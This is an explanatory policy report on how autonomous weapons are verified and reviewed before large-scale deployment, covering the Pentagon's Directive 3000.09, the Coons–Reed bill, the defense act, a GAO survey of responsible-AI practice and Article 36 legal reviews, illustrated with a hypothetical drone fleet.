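# Verification and assurance requirements for autonomous weapons before large-scale deployment

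## What autonomous weapons are and what it means to verify them

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The best-known examples are armed drones, but a missile, a ship's gun or an unmanned boat can also be one. Such weapons have existed for decades, but governments now plan to buy them in larger quantities, and software trained on example images now does more of the target-finding. Both changes bear on an old question in weapons procurement: what must a developer show about a weapon before it is fielded, and what evidence counts as showing it? A weapon is fielded when it becomes available for operational use, as opposed to tests, exercises or experiments.

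### Three categories and the arguments over them

Definitions usually start from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also known as Directive 3000.09, which classifies weapons by who selects the target. A weapon is semi-autonomous if it is intended to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Software may still track and rank potential targets, time the shot and guide the weapon to its target. Early versions of the Switchblade 600, a loitering munition (a drone that circles until it dives into its target), fit this category. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, operators mostly flew it by hand and gave up control only at the final dive. Its guidance could then pursue the chosen target even without a radio link.

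An autonomous weapon selects and engages targets on its own. The Israeli Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, detects enemy radar emitters and destroys them without anyone having to point it at a particular radar. Operator-supervised weapons are a subclass of autonomous weapons in which a person can step in and stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones in roughly these terms, with an operator "on the loop".

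The Altius also shows why autonomous weapons are hard to classify. Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that after the drone identifies a potential target, the operator decides whether to attack. Used this way, the drone is semi-autonomous. A different operating procedure could make the same aircraft autonomous, so an inspector with full access to the hardware and code might still be unable to tell which category it belongs in. There is a similar dispute over the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone mentioned in a 2021 report to the UN Security Council on the war in Libya. Some analysts concluded that it had attacked convoys and retreating fighters without a data link to an operator and was therefore fully autonomous. Its manufacturer, STM, rejects that conclusion.

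The directive counts a particular formation of enemy tanks as a "specific target group", but not a particular model of tank. Just Security describes a case in between. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. The directive doesn't settle whether the drones are still attacking what the operator selected if they now hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. It also doesn't define the "appropriate levels of human judgment" that every such weapon must allow. American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that this vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the circumstances. In June 2026, a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the 2023 directive.

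### How much drones decide for themselves

Outsiders have trouble establishing to what extent drones in current wars pick their own targets. In February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, a drone that can reportedly perceive, select and engage targets without an operator at any stage, and that works where jamming has cut off radio control. That would make it autonomous by the Pentagon's definition, but the label comes from Ukrainian intelligence, which is not a neutral source. Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, the June 2025 drone attack on airfields deep inside Russia, appears to have been semi-autonomous, though only barely. Operators chose the final target groups on their screens, while software could keep a drone flying after it lost its signal, identify and prioritize targets, and detonate the charge on impact.

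*Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, attributes about 70% of Russian casualties to drones. That estimate covers all drones, including those a pilot steers all the way to the target, so it shows how much drones matter but not how autonomous they are. The V2U and Spiderweb cases date from the first half of 2025, and drone technology in this war has moved quickly, so they are better read as a minimum than as the state of the technology at the end of 2026.

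According to Just Security, there is no known report that US forces have deployed an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, and no known official statement that they haven't. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg in June 2026 that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. The same Bloomberg story, carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, describes a revised targeting doctrine from April 2026, according to which the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

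### What "at scale" means at the end of 2026

The clearest sign of American intentions is the budget of the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which the Pentagon set up in 2025 to speed up its adoption of drones. The group received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026, and the Pentagon asked for up to $54.6 billion for fiscal 2027, about 240 times as much, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026).

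The comparison somewhat overstates the growth. A Pentagon official explained in Task & Purpose's *Pentagon's drone strategy calls for putting $54 billion DAWG in the fight* that $53.6 billion of the request consolidates all of the department's unmanned efforts, including training and maintenance, and that the group could take up to five years to spend it. ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production* breaks the sum down as follows.

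| Purpose | Request, fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|
| Buying unmanned systems | $16.9 billion |
| Countering other people's drones | $14.4 billion |
| Contested logistics (supplying forces under attack) | $13.5 billion |
| Collaborative autonomy (systems that work together) | $4.5 billion |
| Institutional systems and personnel | $4.3 billion |

Less than a tenth of the money, then, is for autonomy under that name.

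Congress may also refuse most of it. As MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* explains, the $53.6 billion is in a separate $350 billion package that the administration wants to pass by reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. President Trump renewed his call for the package on November 12 (Rainey, 2026, *Trump Renews Call for $350 Billion Defense Package*). A week later, Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026) quoted Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, saying it was "not going to happen". The regular spending bills provide far less. The House Appropriations Committee approved $1 billion for the group, and the Senate committee's draft adds $3 billion. Even the House figure would be more than four times the 2026 budget. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's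 chief technology officer, has suggested that if the large package fails, the department might give up some expensive conventional weapons to keep funding drones.

Past plans of this kind have slipped. Replicator, the 2023 program whose mission the group inherited, was supposed to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems by August 2025. DroneXL (2026) cites a Washington Times review that put the result in the hundreds, with the exact number classified. Current plans are orders of magnitude larger. The Drone Dominance initiative, which began in December 2025, aims to buy about 340,000 small drones over two years for $1 billion, or roughly $3,000 apiece. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then wants to field hundreds of thousands of autonomous systems, and eventually millions. The totals for small drones do not separate those that choose their own targets from those that a pilot flies. The price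 still affects verification, because nobody will spend much on examining a $3,000 drone individually, whereas the cost of examining a design is spread over every copy.

On September 30, 2026, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a November 30 memo that calls for a nominee for commander by January 7, 2027, and initial operational capability by October 1, 2027. A new combatant command needs a statute. A Senate committee's defense policy bill would create a similar command (Breaking Defense, 2026). If no law passes, the memo's fallback is for the secretary to delegate powers he already has. The command's approved mission statement is about building unmanned capabilities quickly, cheaply and in volume. It doesn't mention testing or assurance,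 though a one-sentence mission statement wouldn't normally include them.

Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who helped present the budget in April, told reporters that the autonomous warfare group turns out new capabilities in weeks and that the Pentagon would not buy "one set baseline" and keep it forever. This matters for verification because most methods start from a fixed design.

### An invented fleet, and the vocabulary of checking

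A hypothetical example helps distinguish the possible requirements. Suppose a military wants to field 10,000 identical drones, each allowed to attack one class of military vehicle inside a fixed area for 30 minutes. Each carries a camera with image-recognition software, a satellite-navigation receiver and a clock, and all run the same program. No operator intervenes after launch. The commander has chosen a class of vehicle and an area but no particular formation, so the drones are autonomous under the directive. The fleet would be only about 3% of the Drone Dominance target.

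The timer is the simplest part of this imaginary weapon, but it is enough to explain the terms that engineers and officials use. It needs a specification, which is a precise statement of what it must or must not do. In this example, the specification is that the drone must not start an attack more than 30 minutes after launch.

Verification means checking that the system meets that written specification. An engineer who reads the code might discover that the count restarts from zero whenever a dip in battery voltage reboots the processor. The drone would then get another half hour, which violates its specification.

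Validation is checking that the specification, and the system built to it, serve the real purpose. Perhaps the commander wanted a 30-minute limit because friendly infantry will enter the area at noon. If the launch slips from 11:30 to 11:40, a drone whose timer works perfectly can still attack at 12:05, when the infantry are there. Verification won't catch this, because the code meets the specification and the error is in the specification itself.

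Test and evaluation means running the system in trials or simulation and judging its performance. The developers might fly the drone 200 times, with weak batteries, in the cold and under jamming, to see whether it ever attacks late. Trials can reveal the reboot fault and the noon problem if the developers think to include a reboot and a delayed launch. Formal verification instead proves mathematically that the code, or a model of it, satisfies the specification in every case the stated assumptions allow. One assumption here would be that the clock is accurate.

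Certification is an authority's formal decision that the timer meets a defined standard, and it is only as reliable as that standard and the evidence behind it. Assurance is the broader work of justifying confidence in the system. It usually produces an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For the timer, the case would combine the code review, the flights, the proof and the reasons for trusting the clock.

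The Pentagon's directive calls for "verification and validation" again and again, and its glossary defines neither word.

### Three demands that go by one name

People who want autonomous weapons "verified" before deployment can mean different things, and a weapon can be verified in one sense but not in another.

They may want evidence that the weapon behaves well. For the invented fleet, this means that the drones attack the right vehicles and leave ambulances and tractors alone, even when the enemy uses decoys and camouflage. Nobody can write down exactly what a given class of vehicle looks like from every angle in every light, so the evidence is mostly statistical and the result is a rate. The Department of Defense directive allows for some error. Its stated aim is to reduce unintended engagements (force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to attack, including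 unacceptable collateral damage) to "acceptable levels". It expressly does not require the lowest possible risk, which a weapon could achieve by never firing, and it gives no figure for what is acceptable.

They may instead want proof that the weapon stays within a boundary, meaning that the drone never starts an attack outside the permitted area or after its 30 minutes, whatever its camera shows. Position and time are numbers, so this requirement can be exact, and a mathematical proof is at least conceivable. But the requirement doesn't restrict what the drone attacks within those limits, so a drone that destroys a school bus inside the area at minute 12 still meets it. The proof also assumes that the drone's navigation data is accurate. If the enemy feeds the receiver false signals, the drone may be outside the area while its software correctly calculates from those signals that it is inside.

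Verification can also mean checking that the particular drone on the launcher runs the software the reviewers approved and takes orders only from people with the authority to give them. Test results and proofs apply to the design, so they cannot show whether somebody has altered a drone's software in a warehouse. In a fleet of 10,000, each drone has to be checked. Cryptography can do much of this checking, but it cannot make the approved software any better. If that software mistakes a common type of truck for its target, a perfect identity check confirms that all 10,000 drones will make the same mistake. The result could be a common-cause failure, in which one fault makes many units fail together.

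One paragraph of the directive contains versions of all three demands. Weapons must function as anticipated against adaptive adversaries. They must complete engagements within the time and area that commanders intend, or else break off or get further input from an operator. They must also be protected against tampering and interference by unauthorized parties, in proportion to the harm that could follow. The directive's standard for behavior and for limits in time and space is "sufficient confidence", and it leaves the officials who review and approve each weapon to decide how much evidence that takes and of what kind.

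## What the United States requires before fielding, and the bills to change it

Directive 3000.09 sets the procedure for American autonomous weapons. The current version took effect on January 25, 2023, and replaced one from 2012. Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon office that handles requests for review, told reporters that the new text "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" and was not a major policy change, according to Breaking Defense (2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) also found no radical change since 2012. It acknowledged that the Pentagon was serious about having a process, but judged the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of such weapons.

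President Trump's memorandum of June 5, 2026 (National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, or NSPM-11) allowed 90 days to revise the 2023 directive, which put the deadline around September 3, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *Trump Signs NSPM-11*. On July 24, Just Security described the update as still pending. As of early December, the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version. It may have finished one without releasing it, but the 2023 directive remains the latest public statement of what a developer must show.

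It isn't clear whether the revision will require more evidence or less, but surrounding events suggest less. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes an earlier order requiring AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models, which implied that the department would reassess its existing restraints. In February and March, the Pentagon took what the association calls unprecedented coercive actions against the AI company Anthropic. The company had rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance.

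### Two approvals by three officials each

The core of the Department of Defense directive is the senior review, in which three officials must approve a weapon before formal development and three must approve it again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest-ranking military officer, take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them for the second. A working group of lawyers, testers, AI specialists and Joint Staff officers supports them. These approvals are in addition to the ordinary procurement requirements.

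For a major program, formal development begins at Milestone B, the decision that starts the main engineering phase. For other programs, it begins after the preliminary design review. Experiments before formal development begins need no senior approval. The definition of fielding is broader. It covers any operational use, whatever the procurement route, and expressly includes prototyping efforts, so a service can't skip the second approval by using drones in operations as prototypes.

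The two panels work from different checklists.

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgment | Demonstrations have shown that the weapon, its doctrine and its training allow this |
| Time and area | The design keeps engagements within the intended limits, or makes the weapon stop or ask an operator | No separate item |
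| Risk to non-targets | The design and the planned use account for it | No separate item |
| Failures and tampering | The design minimizes their probability and consequences | Safeguards are in place, and so is a regime for monitoring changes in environment, data and use |
| Testing | Plans exist | Tests have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it fast enough |
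| Operators | No separate item | Training is adequate and trained operators can readily understand the controls |
| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | A legal review is complete |
| AI principles | Plans exist to follow the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI | The weapon's use of AI will be consistent with them |

The limits on time and area matter most for a weapon that nobody watches after launch. Only the first checklist has a separate item for them, and at that stage the weapon may exist only as a design. The directive's general policy requires confidence that finished weapons respect these limits, but the second panel is not specifically told to check this and would have to judge it from the test results.

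These officials read evidence that others have produced and decide whether it is good enough, which the directive calls verifying but engineers would call certifying. The directive does not require them to commission an independent test or look at code.

If there is an urgent military need, any of the four officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review. The directive doesn't define urgency or limit how long a waiver lasts. But the waiver covers only the approvals and their checklists. The duties to test the weapon and review its legality are in other parts of the directive, so on a plain reading they still apply.

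The directive binds every part of the department. It requires the military departments, Special Operations Command, and the defense agencies and field activities to submit weapons for review. The directive predates the Autonomous Warfare Command, which is supposed to receive "service-like authorities". Vincent reports that the command's planners are to confer with Congress about its acquisition powers by December 31, 2026. If the command develops its own weapons, a revised directive should add it to the list of organizations that must submit them.

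### Weapons that never reach the three officials

The directive does not cover some systems, including cyber tools, unarmed platforms, mines, unguided munitions and munitions that an operator steers by hand. Four groups of weapons that it does cover are exempt from the senior review.

The largest exemption in practice is for semi-autonomous weapons that have no mode in which they are intended to work autonomously. Operator-supervised weapons are also exempt if they select only materiel targets (equipment, not people) and defend staffed installations or crewed vehicles and ships against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one at a time. The classic example is a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles. A similar exemption covers operator-supervised weapons that defend drones and other uncrewed craft, and it is likely to become more important as the military buys more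 of these craft. Autonomous weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel, such as jammers, are also exempt.

An exempt weapon still needs a legal review and what the Department of Defense calls rigorous verification and validation and realistic testing. Before formal development and again before fielding, the service must document why the exemption applies, but the directive names no outside office that has to check this reasoning. The working group advises on whether a weapon needs the senior review, but only if someone asks it to. Combatant commanders must not use or modify an exempt weapon in ways that fall outside the exemption without the senior officials' approval.

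### When a changed weapon needs a new review

Approval has no expiry date. A modified version of an approved weapon must go through the two-stage review again if it differs enough to fall outside what the officials approved. The directive lists five kinds of difference: the algorithms, the intended missions, the operating environments, the targets, and the countermeasures expected from an adversary.

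The rule depends on the word "substantially", which the directive doesn't define. Suppose engineers retrain a drone's image-recognition software on 50,000 new pictures. The software's structure and the drone's missions and targets stay the same, but the drone may now classify some vehicles differently. One engineer could call this routine maintenance, and another could call it a new algorithm. A group that updates its products every few weeks, as the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group aims to do, would face this question often and would have an interest in calling each update routine maintenance.

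After a weapon's initial operational test, any further change, even a small one, must be checked to ensure that "critical safety features have not been degraded". The directive describes these checks partly in terms of operating states and a "state transition matrix", a table of which states can follow which. A drone might have the states searching, attacking and returning. If an update allows it to go from returning back to attacking, the matrix has changed, and the director of operational test and evaluation may order a new test of the whole system. This works well for conventional software but less well for a retrained image classifier, which can cause the drone to attack the wrong vehicles without changing any state or transition.

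The Department of Defense also wants autonomous weapons to be easy to change. Tests must confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram a weapon's algorithms on new input data, and before fielding, the developer must show that they can do so fast enough to correct unintended behavior. This is sensible because a fleet with a known fault that takes a year to fix is dangerous or useless in the meantime. But each correction also produces untested software, and the directive doesn't specify how much of the earlier test evidence still applies.

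### The invented fleet in the flow chart

A flow chart in the directive helps officials determine whether a weapon needs the senior review. A weapon is exempt from review by the three officials if it was approved earlier, is used only semi-autonomously, is used for either of the two kinds of supervised defense, or uses non-lethal force.

The imaginary fleet of 10,000 drones needs the senior review because it meets none of the conditions for an exemption. Nobody has approved the design before. The drones hunt for a class of vehicle, which does not meet the directive's definition of a specific target group. No operator supervises them, they aren't defending anything, and they carry explosives.

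Before formal development, the developer would present the timer and the area limit, explain how the software tells military vehicles from civilian ones, and submit a test plan and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, the second panel would look at the results. If low voltage can reset the timer, the officials would find out only if tests or code analysis had caught the fault.

The officials' approval covers the design, and a change in the number of copies isn't among the five differences that trigger a new review. A service could win approval while planning for 50 drones and later order 10,000. The officials could prevent this by limiting their approval to a set quantity, but they aren't required to.

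If an operator instead picks out a particular formation of vehicles from reconnaissance pictures before each launch, and the manual restricts the drones to attacking that formation, the drones become semi-autonomous with the same hardware and software. One answer in the flow chart changes to yes, and the drones no longer need senior review. The fleet goes through ordinary procurement, with testing, a legal review and a document that explains the exemption.

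This version has an advantage because a person has confirmed that there is a military formation to attack. But if the recognition software mistakes tractors for the target class, it will do so in both versions, so a tractor near the formation is still in danger.

The exemption depends on what the weapon is intended to do. The directive requires the review for weapons that have both modes, so a service can't add a hunting mode to an exempt drone and keep the exemption. But its definition of semi-autonomous weapons includes munitions that lock on to a target after launch and depend on tactics and procedures to "maximize the probability" that only the selected targets are in view. An operating procedure can therefore take the place of a technical limit. The drones will still fly if a commander in a hurry launches them without selecting a target formation, even though this violates the directive.

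### No number and no required method

Evidence about the weapon's behavior must provide "sufficient confidence". Developers must also reduce the probability and consequences of unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while the weapon still does its job. Test plans must meet a "sufficient standard" given the possible consequences of an unintended engagement or interference by unauthorized parties. More dangerous weapons therefore need better evidence, but the requirements set no numerical thresholds.

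Under the directive, the under secretary for research and engineering oversees the establishment of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy in weapons, along with "concrete, testable requirements" for the parts that don't use AI. The thresholds appear in a passage on research priorities, next to the development of new test methods, which suggests that the Pentagon still regarded them as work to be done in 2023.

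The directive sets no maximum error rate. One argument for leaving it out is that a rate tolerable for a gun firing at missiles over open sea would be intolerable for a drone over a town. But the omission matters in a large fleet. If each of the 10,000 drones flies one mission and one mission in 1,000 ends in an unintended engagement, the expected total is ten. At one in 100, it is a hundred. Both rates are compatible with the directive, which doesn't require the officials to multiply the rate by the size of the fleet.

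The directive also leaves the choice of methods open. It calls for the "best-available" means of testing software and, where feasible, automated tools such as simulation. It doesn't mention mathematical proof. A developer may offer a proof, for instance for the timer, and a reviewer may ask for one, but a weapon can pass review without it.

### The Coons–Reed bill

In June 2026, two Democratic senators proposed writing much of the directive into law through the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (Coons and Reed, 2026). The Pentagon can rewrite the directive on its own, but it would need Congress to change a statute. The bill would make it official policy to "maximize uses of autonomy and artificial intelligence capabilities to the extent practicable", under continuous and rigorous human oversight.

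Large parts of the text come from the directive almost word for word. The main differences are these.

| Point | 2023 directive | Coons–Reed bill |
|---|---|---|
| What needs review | Autonomous weapons outside the exemptions | Autonomous weapons and AI capabilities outside the exceptions |
| First review | Before formal development | Before prototyping or formal development |
| Who reviews | Three officials each time | One under secretary, who consults the vice chairman before fielding |
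| Risk levels | None | Two |
| Validity | No expiry | Three years |
| Variants | New review if substantially different | No new review if "substantially similar" |
| Waiver | Deputy secretary can waive the senior review | Under secretary can waive the updated legal review |
| Reporting | No regular report to Congress | Annual report until 2037 |
| Maximum failure rate | None | None |
| Mathematical proof | Not required | Not required |

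Every autonomous weapon that the bill covers goes through the same review, whatever its risk level. A weapon is at Level 1 if its failure would pose little or no risk to human life or safety, and at Level 2 if the risk is moderate to high. The bill calls these categories "levels of human judgment", although they describe how dangerous a weapon is and don't specify what a person has to do. This makes a later clause unclear, because it prohibits lethal force by autonomous weapons without appropriate levels of human judgment, and the bill uses "levels of human judgment" to mean grades of risk.

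The single reviewer would be the under secretary for research and engineering. This would make it clear who is responsible and might well be faster. It would also remove the under secretary for policy from the review and give the decision to the official in charge of developing new military technology. Emil Michael, who holds the post, suggested giving up some conventional weapons to keep paying for drones. His approval is already required before formal development, but the directive also requires two other officials to agree.

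The three-year limit fixes a weakness of the directive, which doesn't require another review of a weapon unless someone admits to having changed it. After three years, the Pentagon would have to review a fielded weapon as if it had never been deployed, so it would also have to look at how the enemy has adapted. Three years is a long time for drones, though. A "substantially similar" variant would also count as verified without any review, and the bill doesn't say what makes two weapons similar or which official decides, while the directive at least lists five respects in which to compare them.

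The strongest clause may be the duty on the director of operational test and evaluation. The director currently sets testing standards and evaluates the weapons under the office's oversight. The bill would require the director to "ensure" that every covered system works as anticipated against realistic adversaries, whether or not it is under oversight. That is a lot of work for an office that Hegseth cut sharply in 2025. The testing clause also has no deadline, and the under secretary's checklist before fielding does not include test results. The closest thing to a deadline is an item in the first review that requires plans for establishing reliability before fielding.

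The Coons and Reed bill would affect the invented fleet more than the table suggests. It requires personnel to "consistently monitor" any deployed autonomous weapon that uses AI and to keep a means of deactivating it. Nobody monitors the 10,000 drones after launch, so by default they would be illegal. To make an exception, the secretary of defense must complete the review and determine that the unsupervised weapon is safer and more reliable for its intended use than verified alternatives under continuous human supervision. He must then notify the congressional defense committees, any one of which can block the exception by objecting within 30 days.

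This comparison is the closest the bill comes to a measurable standard. A fair comparison would require estimating error rates for both kinds of weapon in the same conditions. Because the standard is relative, an unsupervised drone that makes many mistakes could still qualify if the supervised alternative makes more. If the Pentagon has never verified a supervised alternative for that use, it has nothing to compare the drone with.

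The exceptions would also remove testing requirements, which the sponsors may not have intended. They exempt weapons from the bill's general policy as well as the review, and the test director's duty applies only to systems that the policy covers. The bill would therefore not require testing for supervised defensive weapons or for an unsupervised drone that gets the exception. Under the directive, weapons exempt from the senior review must still be tested. These weapons would therefore still be tested as long as the directive keeps that rule, but the purpose of a statute was presumably to stop relying on the directive.

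The bill would make it harder to field the semi-autonomous version of the fleet without review. That version isn't an autonomous weapon, but its image-recognition software would probably count as an "artificial intelligence capability", which also needs review. The bill defines artificial intelligence but not the full phrase, so this isn't certain. If the phrase does cover the software, rewriting the operating manual would no longer avoid the review.

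One clause seems to contain a drafting mistake. It lets the under secretary temporarily waive the updated legal review "for longer than one year", with no upper limit, in response to a real conflict or a compelling national interest. The drafters may have meant "no longer than one year".

The bill requires routine testing to ensure that systems meet "defined safety, security, and effectiveness parameters", and it assigns a new working group to develop safety standards. It doesn't set a numerical failure threshold or a minimum number of tests. Nor does it require formal verification, and what it calls "verification" is again an official's approval. The parameters and standards could later include numbers or proofs, but the bill doesn't require that.

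### The defense act in December 2026

The annual National Defense Authorization Act, which has passed every year for half a century, is a more likely route into law than a separate bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee included rules on AI and autonomous weapons in the version it approved for fiscal 2027. One provision, from Senator Mark Kelly, is meant to ensure that humans retain authority over the lethal use of force, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). It addresses who is responsible for an attack, but not how much testing a weapon needs before it is fielded.

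Neither chamber's version is law. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) traces the progress of both bills through mid-November. The Senate committee approved its bill 18 to 9 and reported it on June 15, but a motion to begin debate failed on July 14, with 50 votes in favor and 46 against. The full Senate had not taken up the bill since. The House passed its version 216 to 212 on July 22, and committee staff then began negotiating a compromise.

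The final text was still not public in early December. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* cites people familiar with the talks who expected it within days. Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA* reports that party leaders were considering combining it with a government funding bill. It is therefore unclear whether the Senate's autonomous weapons rules will become law.

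If no act passes before January 3, 2027, both versions expire and the new Congress must start again. The Coons–Reed bill would also have to be reintroduced, but Democrats won both chambers in November, and Reed is in line to chair the Senate Armed Services Committee, which writes the Senate's defense act. Adam Smith, who is in line to chair the House Armed Services Committee, has said that Democrats' top priority there will be oversight of the Pentagon. President Trump could still veto any resulting law, and his June memorandum told the Pentagon to revise the rules itself.

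For now, a budget rule may restrain large drone fleets more than any of this. Until December 11, the Pentagon is operating under a stopgap law that continues 2026 funding levels. The law generally prevents the department from starting new programs or raising production rates above those of fiscal 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig. This restriction is unrelated to safety and will lapse when Congress passes full-year funding.

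### What is known about compliance

Outsiders will find it hard to tell how well the senior review works. The directive doesn't require the Pentagon to publish its decisions, and in the past the department has been secretive about which weapons have gone through the process. Without the number of applications, rejections and waivers, outsiders can't distinguish a demanding review from a formality. Congress should know somewhat more than the public because the Pentagon has to notify it of waivers, but a notice that officials skipped a review gives it little information about the quality of the reviews they carry out.

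The best recent evidence about actual practice concerns a related set of rules, the six tenets for responsible AI in a 2021 Pentagon memo. They call for oversight, verification and real-time monitoring, among other things. On October 14, 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of ten Pentagon AI projects, including tools that identify targets, process surveillance and support tactical decisions. The office asked one official from each project about the tenets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) summarizes the answers. Most teams had taken "at least initial steps" to follow the tenets. Six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in an operational environment. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with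 the tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

The review covered ten projects, about 3% of the more than 300 AI projects at the Pentagon. It relied on officials' own answers, and some of the projects were at an early stage. Six teams had identified risks, which is, if anything, a good sign, since a team that finds none in a targeting tool probably hasn't looked hard. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the tenets are guidance from a memo and don't have the force of a department instruction. Not all ten projects were weapons. The tenets carry more weight for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, because Directive 3000.09 requires the AI in them to be consistent with the Pentagon's responsible-AI strategy and with its ethical principles for AI, from which the tenets evolved.

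The answers about monitoring are the most relevant to the directive, which requires the senior officials to verify, before an autonomous weapon is fielded, that monitoring is in place to catch changes in the environment, the data and the way troops use the weapon. If any of the three officials who didn't know about monitoring works on a weapon that needs the senior review, that project still has to settle this requirement.

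Staffing may be the more lasting problem. The officials in the survey said better access to people who know the guidelines would help them. The Pentagon's responsible-AI division, which helps manage education on the guidelines, has had authority to hire ten people since 2023. As of February 2026 it had filled three positions, and KJZZ reports that the Accountability Office thinks the Pentagon is unlikely to fill the rest. The Accountability Office recommended that the Pentagon address the shortage and set out more clearly the responsibilities and meeting schedules of the office in charge of AI oversight.

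## Legal weapons reviews and the rules of other states

Treaty law requires a legal review similar to the one American weapons need before fielding. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires any member state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use "in some or all circumstances". More than 170 states have joined the protocol, including Britain, China and Russia. The United States, Israel and India have not, though the US reviews its weapons under its own policy.

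The treaty leaves the procedure to each state, including who should do the review and what evidence they need. States don't have to publish the results or even confirm that they hold reviews, so there is no reliable count of those that do. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) cites dedicated instructions for legal reviews from Australia, Belgium, Denmark, Estonia, Germany and the United States. It cites them to establish what counts as a weapon, so the list isn't meant to be complete, and Britain also conducts reviews. Still, few states have shown publicly how they conduct them.

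A lawyer can review a sword by looking at it. The Lebanese Army's article on legal weapons reviews, *مراجعة قانونية الأسلحة وفق المادة 36 من البروتوكول الإضافي لاتفاقيات جنيف 1949*, points out that complex weapons also require knowledge of their design, production, testing and likely use. Lawyers reviewing an autonomous weapon are especially dependent on engineers, because the weapon's ability to tell an army truck from a delivery truck depends on its software. If the developers tested it only in a desert in summer, the reviewer can approve it for those conditions but has little basis for approving it for a town in winter.

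### From legal rules to performance figures

The rule of distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that this rule limits when, where and how a military may use autonomous weapons, but can't support a blanket ban on existing or near-future ones. If that is right, a reviewer can't judge whether a weapon complies with the rule without knowing the environment in which it will be used.

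Suppose the recognition software in the hypothetical fleet of 10,000 drones attacks 95% of the military vehicles it sees and 1% of the civilian ones. In an area with 50 of each, the drones would attack about 48 military vehicles and, on average, half a civilian one. If the area had 5,000 civilian vehicles instead, the same software would attack about 50 of them, and more than half of all attacks would be on civilian vehicles. This helps explain why older autonomous weapons caused less legal trouble. The Phalanx, a radar-guided ship's gun in service since 1980, fires at missiles and aircraft where there are hardly any civilians.

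The rule of proportionality prohibits attacks that are expected to cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military advantage. The blast radius and how often the drone misses can be measured, but the value of destroying a particular truck at a particular time can't. Army Technology's *Precision weapons and preventing collateral damage* reports that Noam Lubell of the University of Essex told a House of Lords inquiry in 2023 that machines can't weigh civilian harm against military advantage, so using them for that would clearly be unlawful. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), told the inquiry that this reasoning can't be outsourced.

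A commander could instead make the judgment before launch, for the whole area and the full 30 minutes, and give the drones a cruder rule, such as breaking off the attack when they detect a person within 50 meters of the target. The reviewer would then need to know how often the drones fail to detect people within that radius, including people in doorways or under trees.

The duty of precaution includes calling off an attack when it becomes apparent that the target isn't military. Whether a drone can do this depends on when its software stops checking what it sees. If it stops at the start of an eight-second final dive, it can't respond to a school bus that pulls up during the dive.

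### Verifying a target after launch

Precaution also includes target verification, which means confirming that the person or object about to be attacked is a lawful target, not checking software against a specification. Article 57 of the protocol requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target. They can do this before launching a missile at a known radar station, but a commander who launches a drone to look for a class of vehicle doesn't yet know which vehicles it will find.

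According to Sari, the Red Cross suggests that the operator must complete target verification before launching the weapon. He argues that this is impossible when the weapon itself searches for the target. The duty to verify has four elements: gathering information, assessing its reliability, judging the target's legal status, and establishing which particular object the attack will hit. The duty therefore applies to that particular object and continues until someone or something has identified it.

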